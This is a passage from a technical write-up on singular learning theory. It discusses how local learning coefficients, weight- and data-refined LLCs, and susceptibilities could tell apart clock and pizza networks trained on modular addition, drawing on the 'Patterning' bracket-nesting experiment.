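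To measure the effect of width alone, the experimenter trains clocks at two widths and records how much the LLC changes. Suppose 10% more live neurons raise the estimate by 8%, and the estimates for pizzas and clocks differ by 6%. An 8% mismatch in live neurons would then be enough to explain the whole gap. Comparing clocks that use different frequencies gives a second baseline.

The experimenter should choose the sampler's settings on separate networks and then keep them fixed. Several independent runs on each network show how much of the spread is sampling noise. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison at a few values of nβ and γ, because a gap that changes sign between settings reflects the sampler as much as the network.

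Finally, the experiment should report both the share of clocks that the measure misclassifies as pizzas and the share of pizzas it misclassifies as clocks. A statistically significant difference between the averages doesn't guarantee that these error rates are low. With 50 networks in each group, a gap of half a standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.01, but if the values are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages would mislabel 40% of each group. With a gap of two standard deviations, it would still mislabel 16%. To get both error rates below 5%, the averages must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

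The cutoff has to be chosen on one set of networks and its error rates measured on another. Even then, if the cutoff misclassifies none of 50 clock networks, the true error rate for clocks could still be almost 6%.

### Learning coefficients for chosen weights or data

Differences that cancel in a single LLC may show up in finer measures. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduced two. The weight-refined LLC freezes all parameters outside a chosen group, such as one attention head, and measures how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks within that group. The data-refined LLC leaves all parameters free but computes the loss on a different dataset. Both require only small changes to the sampler. For the weight-refined LLC, it discards the part of each step that would move a frozen weight, and for the data-refined LLC, it draws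 its examples from the new dataset.

The experimenters applied both to a two-layer language model with 16 attention heads. They recorded each head's weight-refined LLC throughout training and grouped the curves automatically. The groups matched the types of head identified by other means. Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence from earlier in the text. Their weight-refined LLCs were nearly identical at the end of training, but when measured on computer code, one was clearly higher. The experimenters predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the examples on which losing this one hurt performance most did contain more punctuation and special characters.

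Clock and pizza networks could also have equal totals but different parts. They will probably be harder to distinguish than the two heads, because the heads had different functions, while both algorithms perform modular addition. The experimenters also trust only the order of their estimates, not the values, and they relied more on whole curves over training than on the final estimates.

The pair of squaring networks in the worked example shows that the approach can succeed in principle. When the input weights are frozen and only the output weights vary, the squared loss is exactly quadratic, and the weight-refined λ is half the number of independent directions. That number is the number of independent patterns the hidden neurons produce over the table, multiplied by 59, the number of possible answers.

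Neurons with independent phases can produce 233 patterns: one constant and 58 waves each in a, b, a + b and a − b. Equal-phase neurons respond identically to (a, b) and (b, a), so they can produce only the 146 patterns that stay the same when the inputs are swapped. The weight-refined λ is 6,873.5 for the independent phases and 4,307 for the repaired equal phases, although the two networks have identical outputs. Adding more neurons of the same kinds would not change either λ, so this measure avoids the problem of width.

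The gap comes from whether the neurons treat the two inputs alike. That difference separates the disc from the torus, but both kinds of transformer have something close to a disc in their first layer. The gap is also fragile, since a slight mismatch between the phases would add directions to the exact count. The loss would be almost flat along these directions, so an estimate might or might not count them, depending on γ.

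For transformers, the natural group of weights to test is the query and key matrices. A clock relies on attention that varies with the input, so its query–key LLC should be higher than that of a pizza with the same attention rate. The pizza's LLC would not be zero, because changes to these matrices could make its even attention uneven.

The data-refined LLC could compare each network with itself. This would mean estimating it once on the pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the network's strongest circle, and once on the pairs that lie close together. The two estimates should differ in a pizza and agree in a clock. This comparison largely controls for width, live neurons and training settings, but not for confidence, because a pizza's logits are also weaker on nearly opposite pairs. The definition also requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss on the new data, which a network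 trained on all the pairs usually isn't. Measuring divergence from the network's own predictions would meet this requirement for any subset.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went further and measured how each part of a network responds to each piece of data. They borrowed the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside field. The outside influence here is a small shift in the data towards one example x. The response is the change in an average φ_C, the amount by which the loss rises when only component C varies. Differentiating the average with respect to the size of the shift gives

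χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_x − L),

where ℓ_x is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over parameters sampled near the trained network. The formula involves only the original data, so one sampling run gives the response to every example.

A negative χ means that the changes to C which damage the network overall tend to damage its answer on x more than its answers on most other inputs, as one would expect if C helps to produce that answer. A positive χ suggests that C works against that answer. Baker and colleagues think of χ as roughly the rate at which a component's LLC changes with the data.

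They arranged the values for a small language model in a table of heads against examples and looked for its main patterns. In each layer, one pattern explained more than 95% of the variance, and each of the others explained less than 2%. These fainter patterns separated the induction heads from the other heads.

For modular addition with p = 59, each component would have 3,481 values, one for each input pair (a, b), and one could average them over pairs with the same a − b. In a pizza, the neurons for one circle do little for pairs that lie nearly opposite on it, so their values should rise and fall with a − b at a rate set by the circle's frequency, while a clock's values should stay level. Because the values have signs and belong to separate components, they cannot cancel in a total as contributions to a single LLC can. They would still reflect confidence, so an experimenter should also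 add random noise directly to the logits and check how much of the pattern appears.

The method has since spread to other kinds of network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each trained network as a small Bayesian model of its own, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score the answers of language models. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) objects that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible, which matters for any comparison between networks. The framework includes no independent repeats of training to compare with the spread between networks. Training many seeds of each type would provide them.

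The closest precedent for a clock and pizza experiment is in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so a network could classify all the training strings correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing on the omitted strings then showed which rule each network had learned.

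Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks to find the training examples that affected one solution's LLC more than the other's. Adding strings that were almost nested raised the LLC of the nesting networks and left the counting networks nearly unchanged. Since singular learning theory favours the solution with the lower LLC, they predicted that new networks would count, and all 100 did.

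Wang and Murfet expected a second set of strings to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but it lowered the LLC everywhere, most of all for nesting. More of the new networks then learned nesting, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they had planned. Average accuracy on the omitted strings rose from 31% to 50%. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory of infinitesimal shifts to apply.

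Two features of this experiment do not carry over to modular addition. First, the addition table has no omitted cases on which a clock and a pizza would give different answers, so an experimenter has to use a network's internals or logits to label it as one or the other. Second, almost nested strings are hard for every nesting network, but no pairs are hard for every pizza. For p = 59, each of the 29 frequencies is weakest at its own difference a − b, so pairs that are hard for one pizza are easy for another that uses different frequencies. An experimenter could still predict which pairs would raise each trained pizza's LLC if they became more common, and then test the prediction.
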